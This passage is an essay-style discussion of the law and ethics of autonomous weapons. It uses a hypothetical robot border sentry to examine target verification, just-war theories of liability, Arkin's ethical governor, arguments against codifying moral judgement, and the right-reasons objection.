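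The drone may still be the better choice because the alternative is a bomb that would kill more civilians. The alternative to the sentry, however, is the human guard at the next post, who can usually tell a mop from a rifle. Sari holds that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. On a quiet border, people could often verify targets this way. In a fast attack, waiting for a human might be so dangerous that the law would no longer require it.

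### Can anyone judge a target before it appears?

The ICRC's central objection is that people must assess whether a strike is lawful, but with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activating it, when nobody knows who will trigger a strike. The user therefore has to be sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful for as long as the weapon is active. This is much harder when the targets are people rather than warships, because people's legal status depends on what they do and why.

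The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own profit, the law of war protects him from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in the fighting, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. His clothes and movements could be identical in both cases. The ICRC admits that such judgements are already difficult for people. A guard watching through binoculars might do no better than a camera, but the guard can challenge the man or call the base before shooting.

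Sari agrees that status has to be settled person by person, but concludes that an autonomous weapon has to do the last part of verification itself. Verification means gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and finally confirming that these findings apply to the person about to be struck. Nobody can confirm this when the weapon is activated, because no particular person has been selected yet. If a human had to make every legal assessment beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not hold that view.

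This is a good argument against a rule that machines may never perform any part of a legal assessment, but it does little to justify the sentry. Sari's test is whether a machine can carry out each part to the standard the law sets for people, and the sentry checks only whether someone's clothes match.

Sari also cites a judgment that bears on weapons like the SGR-A1, whose makers treated every human in the Demilitarized Zone as an enemy. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected an argument that attacks were lawful because of the character of the areas where they took place. They held that civilians must be distinguished from combatants case by case. Being inside a fenced area may make a person more likely to be an enemy, but it does not remove the duty to check.

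### Can an armed soldier be out of the fight?

Umbrello and Wood argue that whether soldiers may be attacked can depend on who is attacking them. In one of their cases, a tank brigade in the desert meets a platoon of Iraqi foot soldiers who have rifles but no radio and no weapon that could harm a tank. No other troops or civilians are nearby. The Iraqis are healthy, armed and in uniform, and they have not surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood conclude that they are arguably hors de combat (out of the fight) because they can do nothing to affect the tanks. If the tanks were escorting infantry, the same Iraqis would not be hors de combat, because their rifles could kill the infantry.

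At the border, this would mean that a rifleman approaching an armoured sentry on an empty plain might not be a lawful target, but would become one if the human guard were within his range, even though nothing about the rifleman had changed. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard could be programmed even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to change its targeting rules as conditions change.

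Their reading protects more soldiers than the usual one, and they accept that others may reasonably disagree. Armies regularly bomb troops who cannot hit back. In the later article, Wood calls the broad view of defencelessness "arguably incorrect" because an enemy who has been neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. That narrower view is easier to program, but it still depends on whether a person is a captive or incapacitated, which his uniform does not show.

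### Walzer and McMahan on who is liable to attack

People on all sides of the legal dispute assume that a healthy enemy soldier who is fighting is a legitimate target. Philosophers of just war, who study when and how fighting is morally permissible, disagree about why he is one. Someone is liable to attack if he has lost his usual right not to be attacked, so that attacking him does not wrong him.

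In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that liability to attack depends on being a combatant. Soldiers are trained and armed to harm their enemies, and by taking on that role they lose their immunity from attack, whichever side is in the right. Soldiers on each side may therefore kill those on the other, which Walzer calls the moral equality of soldiers. This applies to reluctant conscripts as much as to enthusiasts. If Walzer is right, a uniform is very good evidence of liability, because it marks the wearer as a combatant.

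Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people become liable to defensive killing when they are morally responsible for a *wrongful* threat, not whenever they pose a threat. A police officer who aims at a murderer in the middle of his crimes threatens him, but the murderer does not gain a right to shoot the officer. Similarly, soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their rights, so the invaders wrong them by killing them, even if the invaders follow every rule of war. Among the invaders, a volunteer who knows that the war is unjust is more responsible than a conscript whose government has lied to him and threatened him with prison, even though both wear the same uniform.

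Suppose two identical robot sentries face each other across a border, each programmed to target the other army's uniform. One army is an unjust aggressor and the other is only defending itself. Walzer would still regard the soldiers on both sides as legitimate targets, but McMahan would say that only the aggressor's soldiers can be liable to attack. Better cameras would not help the sentries detect the difference between the armies, because it lies in why they are fighting.

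Neither a robot sentry nor a human guard can tell from clothing whether someone may be attacked. If McMahan is right, though, the guard has to ask himself before taking up the post whether he should be killing anyone in this war. He may answer badly, but he can refuse to serve. The robot can't consider the question, so the people who deploy it have to answer for themselves and for the robot.

Critics argue that McMahan's account makes it hard to protect civilians in any workable way. Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for "Killing in War"* (2010) pointed out that many soldiers contribute little to an unjust war, while many civilians contribute something through their taxes and votes. If a small degree of responsibility is enough to make people liable to attack, a great many civilians become legitimate targets, but if a large degree is required, many soldiers are not legitimate targets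 and even a just war becomes very difficult to fight.

McMahan himself accepts laws that treat soldiers on both sides alike, whatever their individual responsibility, because each side usually believes its cause is just and no court can settle the matter during the war. He and Walzer can therefore both endorse a legal rule that lets soldiers fire on uniformed enemies. Walzer thinks the rule identifies people who have lost their immunity, whereas McMahan thinks it limits the damage when nobody can reliably identify them.

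An armed fourteen-year-old in uniform can be as dangerous as an adult, but is much less responsible for the danger. In *An Ethical Perspective on Child Soldiers* (2010), McMahan argued that soldiers may have to show restraint towards children even at some added risk to themselves, which gives the guard a moral reason to hesitate.

### Age, sex, dress and behaviour

In many wars one side wears no uniform, so attackers look for other signs. Article 36 objects that the patterns behind the "signature strikes" mentioned earlier do not match the legal categories closely enough. Deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group or is directly participating in hostilities requires judging the particular circumstances. The organisation argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough, even when combined with the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. In a civil war, ordinary people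 may carry guns for their own protection.

Age and sex are much weaker evidence than a uniform. An army issues uniforms to mark its fighters, while youth and maleness are only correlated with fighting. Most of the fighters in a valley may be young men even though most of the young men there have never fought. As Sari notes, under the American military's manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

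Another objection to selecting targets by sex or age is that it is unfair. Article 36 points out that people can stop wearing insignia but can't easily change their sex, and it regards distinctions based on such fixed traits as especially hard to justify. A man of twenty-five also can't change his age to show that he is harmless. The law of war forbids adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion. A target profile that treated being male as one reason to attack would give civilian men less protection than civilian women.

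People can take off traditional dress associated with a particular group, but they wear it out of faith, custom or habit, not to show that they are fighters. If an army adds it to a target profile, civilians have to give up their ordinary clothes to be safe, while fighters can change theirs to avoid being targeted. The profile would then mainly match people who had no reason to think their clothes put them in danger.

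Behaviour can be better evidence than any of these if it is the behaviour that makes an attack lawful. Wood proposes that machines facing people in civilian clothes should hold fire until those people use weapons in a way that amounts to direct participation in hostilities, for example by aiming at soldiers or at others whom the law protects. Such conduct differs from a signature such as travelling in a group of men, which many innocent people share. However, someone who acts as a lookout, telephones targets to a mortar crew or buries a bomb may be participating directly without visibly using a weapon, and a cautious machine would often miss him. Missing him is a better error than attacking a civilian if the law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt, but a machine that mistakes mops for rifles could still misjudge behaviour.

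### The charge that the sentry reduces people to data

Article 36's more basic objection would apply even if the machine always struck lawful targets. It argues that algorithmic targeting treats human beings as objects and fails to recognize their equal worth. They are reduced to data in a program written in advance, and nobody considers at the time whether there is an alternative to attacking them.

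Older weapons are used with even less regard for the individual. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference without seeing anyone there, and the shell will kill whoever is nearby. If the wrong lies in failing to see the victim as a person, it is odd to accept artillery but condemn a machine that at least checks for a uniform. Critics can answer that an officer decided to shell that place at that time and could have thought about who was there. Nobody makes a comparable decision when a robot sentry fires. This answer is stronger for a sentry left alone for months than for one that an officer switches on for ten minutes to stop an attack he can see coming. The ban on anti-personnel mines does not settle the argument, because the ICRC attributes it to the mines' indiscriminate effects and not to any insult in being killed by a device.

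Uniforms also reduce people to a category. A guard who fires at an enemy uniform 300 metres away knows almost nothing about the man wearing it. But the guard can notice more than the robot sentry can. If the figure drops his rifle or turns out to be a child, the guard can stop seeing only an enemy soldier, while the sentry's description of him stays the same. The charge is therefore strongest where clothing leaves out something important about the person, and weakest against a machine that could recognise all the hard cases and spare everyone the law protects. Article 36 would still object to that machine, because its complaint is about how victims are selected, whoever they are.

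## Can rules written in advance replace moral judgement?

Engineers could add a rule for each of the sentry's mistakes. It could hold fire when a sleeve carries a red cross, when a soldier's hands are up, or when the figure is the size of a child. If the rules covered everything that bears on whether to shoot, people could do all the moral thinking in advance, and the machine would only have to apply the rules. This depends on codifiability, the claim that people can write down everything morality requires as rules that can be applied without further judgement.

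### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the best-known attempt to build a weapon on this principle. Their "ethical governor" of 2009 is a program that sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks each proposed use of lethal force against a set of rules and blocks any that fail, but it does not look for targets itself.

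Some of the rules are prohibitions, which forbid lethal force in certain circumstances. Those that come from the law of war stay in the robot's memory between missions, and changing them takes special permission with two keys. Other rules are obligations, which require lethal force in certain circumstances. They come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may or must fire on a particular mission. Engineers write each rule as a logical formula built from simple statements that the robot's software marks as true or false. For instance, the rule protecting cultural property forbids an attack if "the robot has identified the target" and "the target is close to a cultural landmark" are both true.

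Before any of this begins, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. Let *D* mean that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Let *F*₁ to *F*ₘ be the prohibitions, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations, and *P* the condition that some available weapon and release point would keep the expected damage to civilians within the limit set for that target. The governor releases the weapon only if

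*D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … or *O*ₙ) and *P*.

The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It therefore leaves alone any lawful target that no order requires it to attack, whereas the sentry has no such condition and fires at every match.

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft on a "hunter-killer" mission finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it is permitted to attack.

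| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The control software proposes attacking the group. |
| Evidence | The governor records that the target is a group of enemy soldiers, that the identification is confident, that the group is inside the zone, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. |
| Prohibitions | The cultural property rule applies, because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. |
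| Result | The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the planning software. It never checks the obligations. |

Most people would welcome this outcome, but the rule applied because of the cemetery, regardless of the funeral. If the soldiers had been burying their comrade in an open field, the cultural property rule would not have protected them, and the weapon could have fired under an order to engage groups of enemy soldiers. An engineer could add a rule about funerals, but would then have to specify what counts as one.

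In another scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a parked taxi to the south. An order requires it to attack convoys. The software searches its weapons and release points until it finds a strike that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. It accepts that result because the designers filled in a table, using invented values, that allows a little harm to civilians for a target of that priority. People therefore decided how much the passengers' lives counted before the aircraft encountered the taxi, just as people set *r* for the sentry.

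The governor's logic is simple, and its output depends on whether the statements it receives are true. Arkin's group said that a major assumption of the work was that targets could be identified accurately. Arkin expected that robots would eventually identify targets better than people can in the confusion of battle, and suggested that they might come to treat people more humanely than people treat each other. It is unclear whether any army adopted the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the US Defense Department gave little or no feedback on such projects.

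### The argument against codifiability

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, critics mainly object that technical limitations prevent computers from exercising the human-level judgement that distinction requires. That objection loses force as computers improve. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for one that would not, and published it in 2015. A blog post about their paper, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out the argument in three steps:

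1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

To conclude from this that people should refrain from using such weapons, one must add that whoever or whatever selects people to kill has to exercise moral judgement. Purves and colleagues took this premise from just war theory.

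They spent little time on premise 1, which they thought followed from the fact that engineers program computers with step-by-step instructions. For premise 2 they drew on a debate that John McDowell had opened in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell argued that nobody could reduce a reasonably adult moral outlook to a set of rules. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike its own author as wrong. If someone who has written down everything she believes about fairness can still see that her code gives an unfair answer, she must understand something about fairness that she did not write down.

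Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, a view known as particularism. His reason is that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library. Similarly, the fact that a soldier is walking towards the border post is a reason to fire if he is attacking, but a reason to hold fire if he is coming to surrender.

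Defenders of principles reply that these examples describe the reason too loosely. The attack, not the walking, counts in favour of firing, and an attack may always do so. W. D. Ross held a similar view in 1930. He thought morality includes a short list of duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that each provides a pro tanto reason, which always counts but which other reasons can outweigh. An engineer could program this list, but Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties against one another. He thought people could only study the situation until they reached a considered opinion about which duty mattered more.

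Purves and colleagues argued that every main school of moral theory requires some judgement, so their case does not depend on particularism being true. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct that require no exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks that right acts are those that the best set of rules would allow, accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation. Followers of Kant need judgement to describe a proposed act before they can test whether it is permissible.

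These philosophers disagree about whether a complete moral code exists. A utilitarian can state one in a sentence: do whatever produces the most well-being. But the philosophers agree that nobody could use such a code without judgement, which is enough to refute codifiability as defined above. It does not show that a machine could never supply the judgement. *Should we stop killer robots* finds premise 2 plausible but far from certain, and warns that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved. Purves and colleagues accepted that they might be mistaken, but maintained that, if they were right, the argument would apply to every future machine.

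### Rules for applying rules

Suppose engineers give the sentry the rule "hold fire on anyone who is surrendering". The sentry needs a way to recognise surrender, so they add that raised hands count as surrender. A soldier might raise a hand to throw a grenade, so they add "unless the hands hold a weapon". Then a man limps forward holding his walking stick above his head, and the sentry has to classify the stick as a weapon or not. Each addition explains how to apply the previous rule but introduces a new term that the machine must also be able to apply.

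In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argued that a rule for applying rules could not replace judgement, because people would need judgement to apply that rule too. Kant concluded that people can improve their judgement through practice but cannot acquire it by learning more rules. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules of the profession and still misapply them.

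In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to count in twos but, after reaching 1,000, writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists that he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misunderstand that explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot always depend on interpreting it, and that at some point people simply act as their training and shared practice have taught them.

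This argument gives critics of autonomous weapons only limited support. If explanation has to stop somewhere for people, it can stop somewhere for machines too, and the sentry's regress ends in practice when its classifier returns a score and the gun responds. The regress shows that written rules are never enough on their own, but it does not prove that a machine cannot follow a rule. Arkin's governor also depends heavily on the software that marks a target as identified. The human guard relies on a lifetime among other people, which has taught him what giving up looks like and why anyone would want to spare a man who does it. When he sees the walking stick, he can ask what the exception for weapons was meant to prevent.

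Schieman identifies three difficulties for any machine that has to follow the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them takes "global reasoning". For example, "near a hospital" covers a much larger area for a bomb than for a rifle. A ceasefire announced that morning can make an attack unlawful even though nothing has changed at the border. Schieman treats these difficulties as an ambitious research programme, not as proof that nobody can overcome them.

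One proposal is to have the machine freeze whenever a situation is too complex for its rules. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, replied that recognising a situation as complex already takes discretion. This is a good objection in the case of a machine like the sentry, whose score measures only how well a jacket matches. But freezing at low scores can still prevent some mistakes, because many confusing situations produce them.

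### Orwell and Scharre

In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell recalled going out to shoot at Fascist soldiers in the trenches near Huesca. A man jumped out of the trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own side, but said the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

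Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes about military technology, tells a similar story in *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was watching from a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six walked slowly around them with some goats, looking over at them. She was scouting for the Taliban, and the team later realised that a chirping noise they had heard came from her radio. Fighters soon arrived. Scharre points out that the law of war sets no minimum age for a lawful target, so her scouting made her a lawful target. When the soldiers discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her.

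Both refusals depended only on information a camera could collect, since the trousers and the girl's size were in plain view. The sentry would not have fired on the girl, because she was not in uniform, and it might not have fired on Orwell's soldier if he had left enough of his uniform in the trench. A more sophisticated machine that could recognise scouting, and had orders to attack anyone taking a direct part in the fighting, would have fired on the girl unless someone had also thought to give it a rule about children.

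Someone could easily have written a rule in advance to protect the girl in Scharre's story. "Never fire on a small child" is a short rule, and software can estimate a person's height. The story shows that the law permits killings that decent soldiers would refuse to carry out, but it does not show that decency can't be written into rules. The rule might need an exception for a child about to throw a grenade, and McDowell would expect further exceptions after that. Even so, a crude rule that erred on the side of holding fire would have saved this girl.

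Orwell's case is harder to turn into a rule. "Hold fire on men who are holding up their trousers" would be absurd and wouldn't protect a soldier who was washing or lighting a cigarette. "Hold fire on anyone who strikes you as a fellow human being" covers all of these men but leaves the judgement entirely to whoever applies it. The runner was still an enemy and would have been just as dangerous once he had fastened his trousers. Orwell gave weight to a fact that no order had told him to look for. He hadn't found a mistake in his orders, since many people would say that he was free to spare the man but not obliged to.

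People do not reliably use their freedom to spare an enemy. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Walzer discusses Graves and Orwell together in *Just and Unjust Wars*, among other stories of "naked soldiers". Mercy that depends on who is holding the rifle is poor protection, but the sergeant's orders would not have protected the soldier at all.

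The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) bases an argument against autonomous weapons on this fact, while accepting for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than people do. Their companion essay, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, describes the law as setting a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Human soldiers normally do less harm than that, out of compassion, for political reasons, or for no apparent reason. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target it found would raise the harm to the ceiling.

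Arkin's governor does not quite fit this description, because it fires only when an order requires it to. A commander could spare many lawful targets by writing few such orders, but only by type of target. Once the governor is ordered to attack enemy soldiers in the open, it has no way to make an exception for one of them because of his trousers.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that engineers might one day build machines that sometimes refrain from lawful attacks, and that this would weaken their argument. The extent depends on why human restraint matters. If the benefit is only that fewer people die, a sentry that ignored one match in ten at random would provide some of it. But nobody would call that mercy, because nothing about the people it spared would have affected its behaviour. Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility of choice even when a soldier acts on a whim, so they need to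 explain why a whim is better than a random number. Orwell's case suggests an answer, since he was responding to the man in front of him, but this is less help in defending whims.

They also do not call for an absolute ban. They accept that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering by following the law more closely, this could outweigh the loss of choice.

### Is there a legal duty to exercise discretion?

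Orwell was free to hold his fire, but some lawyers argue that attackers also have a duty to keep their minds open until the last moment. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) find the usual explanations for the common intuition that machines should not decide to kill unsatisfying. They base their own on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. They argue that a state at war wields executive power over individuals, so it must exercise proper discretion, as it would in deciding whether to deport someone.

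Officials who have discretion must consider each case in light of the purpose of their powers and the interests of the people affected. They may not "fetter" their discretion by settling every case in advance. Lieblich gives two reasons: respect for individuals, who are entitled to have somebody consider their circumstances, and the fact that nobody can foresee enough of a complicated world to make good decisions entirely in advance. Lieblich argues that an autonomous weapon's program binds the state's discretion in this way. He connects this with the treaty duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations.

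Administrative law allows officials to have rules. In *British Oxygen*, a British case that Lieblich cites, a ministry refused to pay grants on any item costing less than £25. The judges let the rule stand, provided that officials were willing to listen to anyone who had something new to say. This standard is useful for judging the sentry. It would not condemn the sentry just for having a rule about uniforms, but the sentry fails it because a soldier has no way to tell it anything that its rule leaves out.

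One objection Lieblich considered is that programmers exercise discretion when they write the software. He answered that they do so too early, before anyone knows who will be affected. Another is that the commander exercises discretion when deploying the weapon. Lieblich replied that if the commander can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, the weapon is too simple to meet the law's complex standards, and if not, the commander has not really decided what it will do. The first half of this reply is too strong, because a commander can foresee exactly what a machine will do on an empty stretch of sea, where very simple behaviour may be lawful.

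A bullet also cannot respond to new circumstances, but Lieblich pointed out that circumstances rarely change between the shot and the impact. They certainly will change while a robot sentry stands guard for months. He accepted that landmines have the same fault, but thought them less tempting because a commander knows that a mine has no judgement and restricts its use accordingly, but may trust a machine that appears to exercise discretion.

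The main weakness of the argument is its starting point. Lieblich acknowledged that the traditional law of war treated war as a struggle between whole societies and left no place for individual consideration. He thought this outdated because most modern wars set powerful states against armed groups in weak ones, where the attacking state may be the only authority able to protect civilians. This reasoning applies least to the sentry's border, which has a regular army on each side. Lieblich answered that discretion is still necessary there, if only to determine whether a particular soldier is hors de combat. The sentry cannot perform even this duty, which is smaller than the one an official owes to an applicant.

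His conclusion also depends on the limits of the machines. He argued that autonomous weapons must not make final decisions to kill as long as they cannot think about their own thinking (metacognition), so his argument would not exclude a machine that could.

### Soldiers follow orders too

Many armies want soldiers to act more or less as the sentry does, because hesitation can get people killed. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, uses this point against Lieblich and Benvenisti. Bassok relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who called orders "exclusionary reasons", meaning reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A private told to hold a bridge is not supposed to work out whether it is worth holding, because the order is meant to spare him that decision. Soldiers must disobey only manifestly unlawful orders, and they can recognise one without applying the tests of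 administrative law.

If Bassok is right, the human guard has no general legal duty to reconsider each shot, and the legal difference between him and the sentry is smaller than Lieblich and Benvenisti think. But Bassok thinks soldiers would still differ from autonomous weapons even if military lawyers had checked every order against administrative law, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders that the lawyers have approved. Bassok attributes these refusals to emotion rather than reason. On Lieblich and Benvenisti's account, no difference would remain once the lawyers had checked every order.

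That fits Orwell, who wrote that one doesn't feel like shooting at such a man. But feeling and reasoning may not be separate here. The sight of the trousers changed how Orwell felt because it reminded him that his target was a person much like himself, which was both true and relevant. Fear and hatred also change how soldiers see an enemy, usually for the worse, so emotion alone does not explain what was good about his refusal.

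Machines could refuse some orders. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether they should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful or appear immoral. Arkin's governor already blocks attacks that break its prohibitions. But if lawyers drafted those prohibitions, a mistake in their reading of the law would affect both the prohibitions and the order. The governor would not catch that mistake, though a soldier who found the order appalling might.

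The comparison with soldiers therefore refutes the claim that human beings weigh every shot afresh. It also shows that following rules is not in itself a moral failing, since rules of engagement often protect civilians from soldiers' bad judgement. But it does not show that soldiers have only rules to guide them.

### MacIntosh and the rule of law

Against this objection, MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that commitment to the rule of law requires us to automate it as far as possible. In MacIntosh's view, the rule of law means that people live under principles applied impartially, but human officials are biased, tired and weak-willed. Robots could apply the same principles without these failings. Programmers can write the rules at leisure rather than under fire, have colleagues check their work and consult interest groups.

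One example is a civil war in which a foreign government wants to arm one side but fears that the fighters will use the weapons to take revenge on a rival religious group. Autonomous weapons programmed by the foreign government might win the war without massacres. This is a serious argument because, although the rules would be cruder than a good soldier's judgement, the alternative is the judgement of vengeful fighters. But it assumes that the foreign government is less partial than the fighters and that its weapons could tell the two sides apart, which would be difficult if neither wore a uniform.

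MacIntosh also argues that no single agent has to master all of morality. A detective need not know how to choose a jury, and a private does not do a general's job, so a robot would need only enough moral competence for its own post. But even a post as narrow as the sentry's may require a lot of moral competence, because a private makes the army's last check before somebody dies. The private may be the only person who can see that the general has misjudged the situation.

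The case also rests on law being less precise than people imagine. MacIntosh imagines a machine that reduces prison sentences according to the offender's remorse, rated on a scale from one to ten. We might come to think this good enough, because law and morality leave considerable latitude. A machine could also choose at random among the plausible readings of a law and then put together an argument for its choice, and the result might be indistinguishable from ordinary judging.

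In the sentencing example, however, a human interviewer assesses the remorse and gives the machine the number. The machine only does the arithmetic, as Arkin's governor does once something else has established that a target is an enemy. MacIntosh acknowledges this division and thinks perception is harder to automate than the "higher" work of law and morality. That may be true for tax returns. But recognising whether an offender is sorry, or a soldier is giving up, already takes an understanding of people, so it cannot be treated as low-level perception to which the moral work is added later.

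The tolerance for rough results does not extend to killing either, because a man shot by the sentry cannot appeal, as someone with a wrong tax bill can. The law presumes in cases of doubt that a man is a civilian, so it does not allow a random choice between a reading that makes him a civilian and one that makes him a target, though choosing at random between two defensible readings may be fair in a contract dispute.

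MacIntosh himself makes the most important concession, that a robot that obeyed the law blindly would not understand what law is. He distinguishes a "rote" conception of law, as the literal application of unambiguous rules, from a "deliberation" conception, as a continuing argument about what the rules should be and how they apply. Only the rote conception makes law look fully automatable, but even on that conception, he says, understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. The sentry and the governor both fail by that standard, though MacIntosh thinks better machines might pass.

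*Should we stop killer robots* is more convincing when it compares machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. In its hypothetical example, a soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong person 20% of the time because he is slow and misses things, while a machine without moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Even if premise 2 is true, the soldier is not necessarily the better choice. Purves and colleagues conceded some of this. Their main reply was a separate argument, the right-reasons objection, which holds that machines cannot act for the reasons that justify killing.

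### Can training replace written rules?

Premise 1 of the argument against codifiability assumes that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write that judgement down. This seemed more plausible when engineers wrote most software by hand. Purves and colleagues cited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that no computer working from a discrete list of instructions could reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge behind human decisions. But as the muddy uniform showed, a trained classifier does not need a written description of what it recognises. It still runs on exact instructions, but they specify how to multiply and add numbers and do not define a uniform.

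The same could be true of moral judgement. *Should we stop killer robots* suggests that machines might infer moral principles from large numbers of sample cases. MacIntosh proposes exposing a robot to people's unsystematic moral reactions so that it learns to copy them, which might work even if nobody could state a rule that explained those reactions. If so, premise 1 is false, and the original argument fails against trained machines.

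McDowell's account of virtue may make machines that learn from examples look more promising. If a kind person has learned through upbringing and experience to see what a situation calls for, rather than following a code, then training on examples is a better model of moral education than programming is. McDowell's reasons for denying that morality can be codified therefore count against Arkin's governor, but they would need further premises to count against a machine that learned.

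The sentry learned only to recognise clothing. It still follows a very short, explicit rule to shoot whoever is wearing the uniform, and recognising the uniform more flexibly does not improve that rule.

A different machine might learn from images that experienced soldiers had labelled "fire" and "hold fire". It could pick up patterns that no one had described, and might spare small children without a rule about them. Orwell's soldier would be a harder test, because such cases are rare and soldiers disagree about them, as Graves and his sergeant did. A program could match nearly all of the labels and still classify the man holding up his trousers as an ordinary running enemy. McDowell quoted Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and the same is true of a classifier with 98% accuracy.

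More examples would reduce these errors, perhaps to below most soldiers' error rate. But, as with a value of *r* learned from guards' records, a person would still have to judge whether the soldiers who supplied the labels were right. Language models differ in that they can discuss a rule as well as apply it.

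## Does it matter why the machine attacks, if it attacks the right person?

Suppose engineers have corrected every fault in the sentry described so far. It recognises surrender, wounds, medics and children, it ignores hunters in surplus jackets, and it fires only on enemy soldiers whom the guard at the next post would also be right to shoot. No real machine is likely to be this good, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats it as certain that robots will sometimes err. But imagining such a machine lets us set aside every complaint about accuracy. If something is still wrong when this sentry shoots the advancing rifleman, better engineering will not fix it.

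### The right-reasons objection

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that there would still be something wrong with a machine's attack on the right person. In their view, whoever kills in war must do so for the reasons that justify the killing, such as the fact that the target is taking part in an unjust attack. A machine does not act for reasons, so it cannot kill for the right ones, however well it picks its targets.

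The first premise has a long history. Just war theory requires a state to have the right intention when it goes to war, so a government acts wrongly if it uses an invasion as a pretext for seizing its neighbour's oilfields, even though the invasion gives it a just cause. Purves and colleagues extended the requirement to soldiers on the battlefield. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace this concern with the individual soldier's will to Augustine and Aquinas.

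The second premise depends on what it is to act for a reason. On one theory, associated with Donald Davidson, a desire and a belief together produce the act. The guard fires because he wants to stop the attack and believes that firing will stop it. On another theory, which T. M. Scanlon defends, the person sees something as counting in favour of the act. Both theories require mental states, and Skerker and colleagues think these probably require consciousness.

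The perfected sentry passes one test for acting on a reason because, like the guard, it lowers its weapon if the rifle turns out to be a crutch. But responding to the right facts is not enough. A door lock opens only for the right key, and nobody thinks it treats the key's shape as a reason. A classifier with a long list of exceptions doesn't grasp why the facts it responds to matter, though it is disputed whether a far more complex machine could.

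### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two cases. In the first, a man wants to murder members of an ethnic group he hates, but knows he would not get away with it in peacetime. Then a neighbouring state, populated mainly by that group, invades his country. He joins the army and kills scores of enemy soldiers. His country's cause is just and he obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, but he kills each man out of racial hatred. Purves and colleagues expect people to find it wrong to send him if the army could send someone with better motives, even though the same enemy soldiers would die. The second case, meant for anyone who thinks a soldier's motives are a private matter, is a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy.

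The second case, a sociopath, is closer to the sentry, because the racist acts for bad reasons and the sentry acts for none. The sociopath takes no pleasure in harming people, but he doesn't see harm as a reason against an act. He joins the same just war, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he kills efficiently and within the rules. Purves and colleagues conclude that anyone who is troubled by sending him should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They accept that some sociopaths will always get into armies because screening is difficult. Deliberately deploying large numbers of them would be different, and an army does the equivalent when it replaces its guards with sentries.

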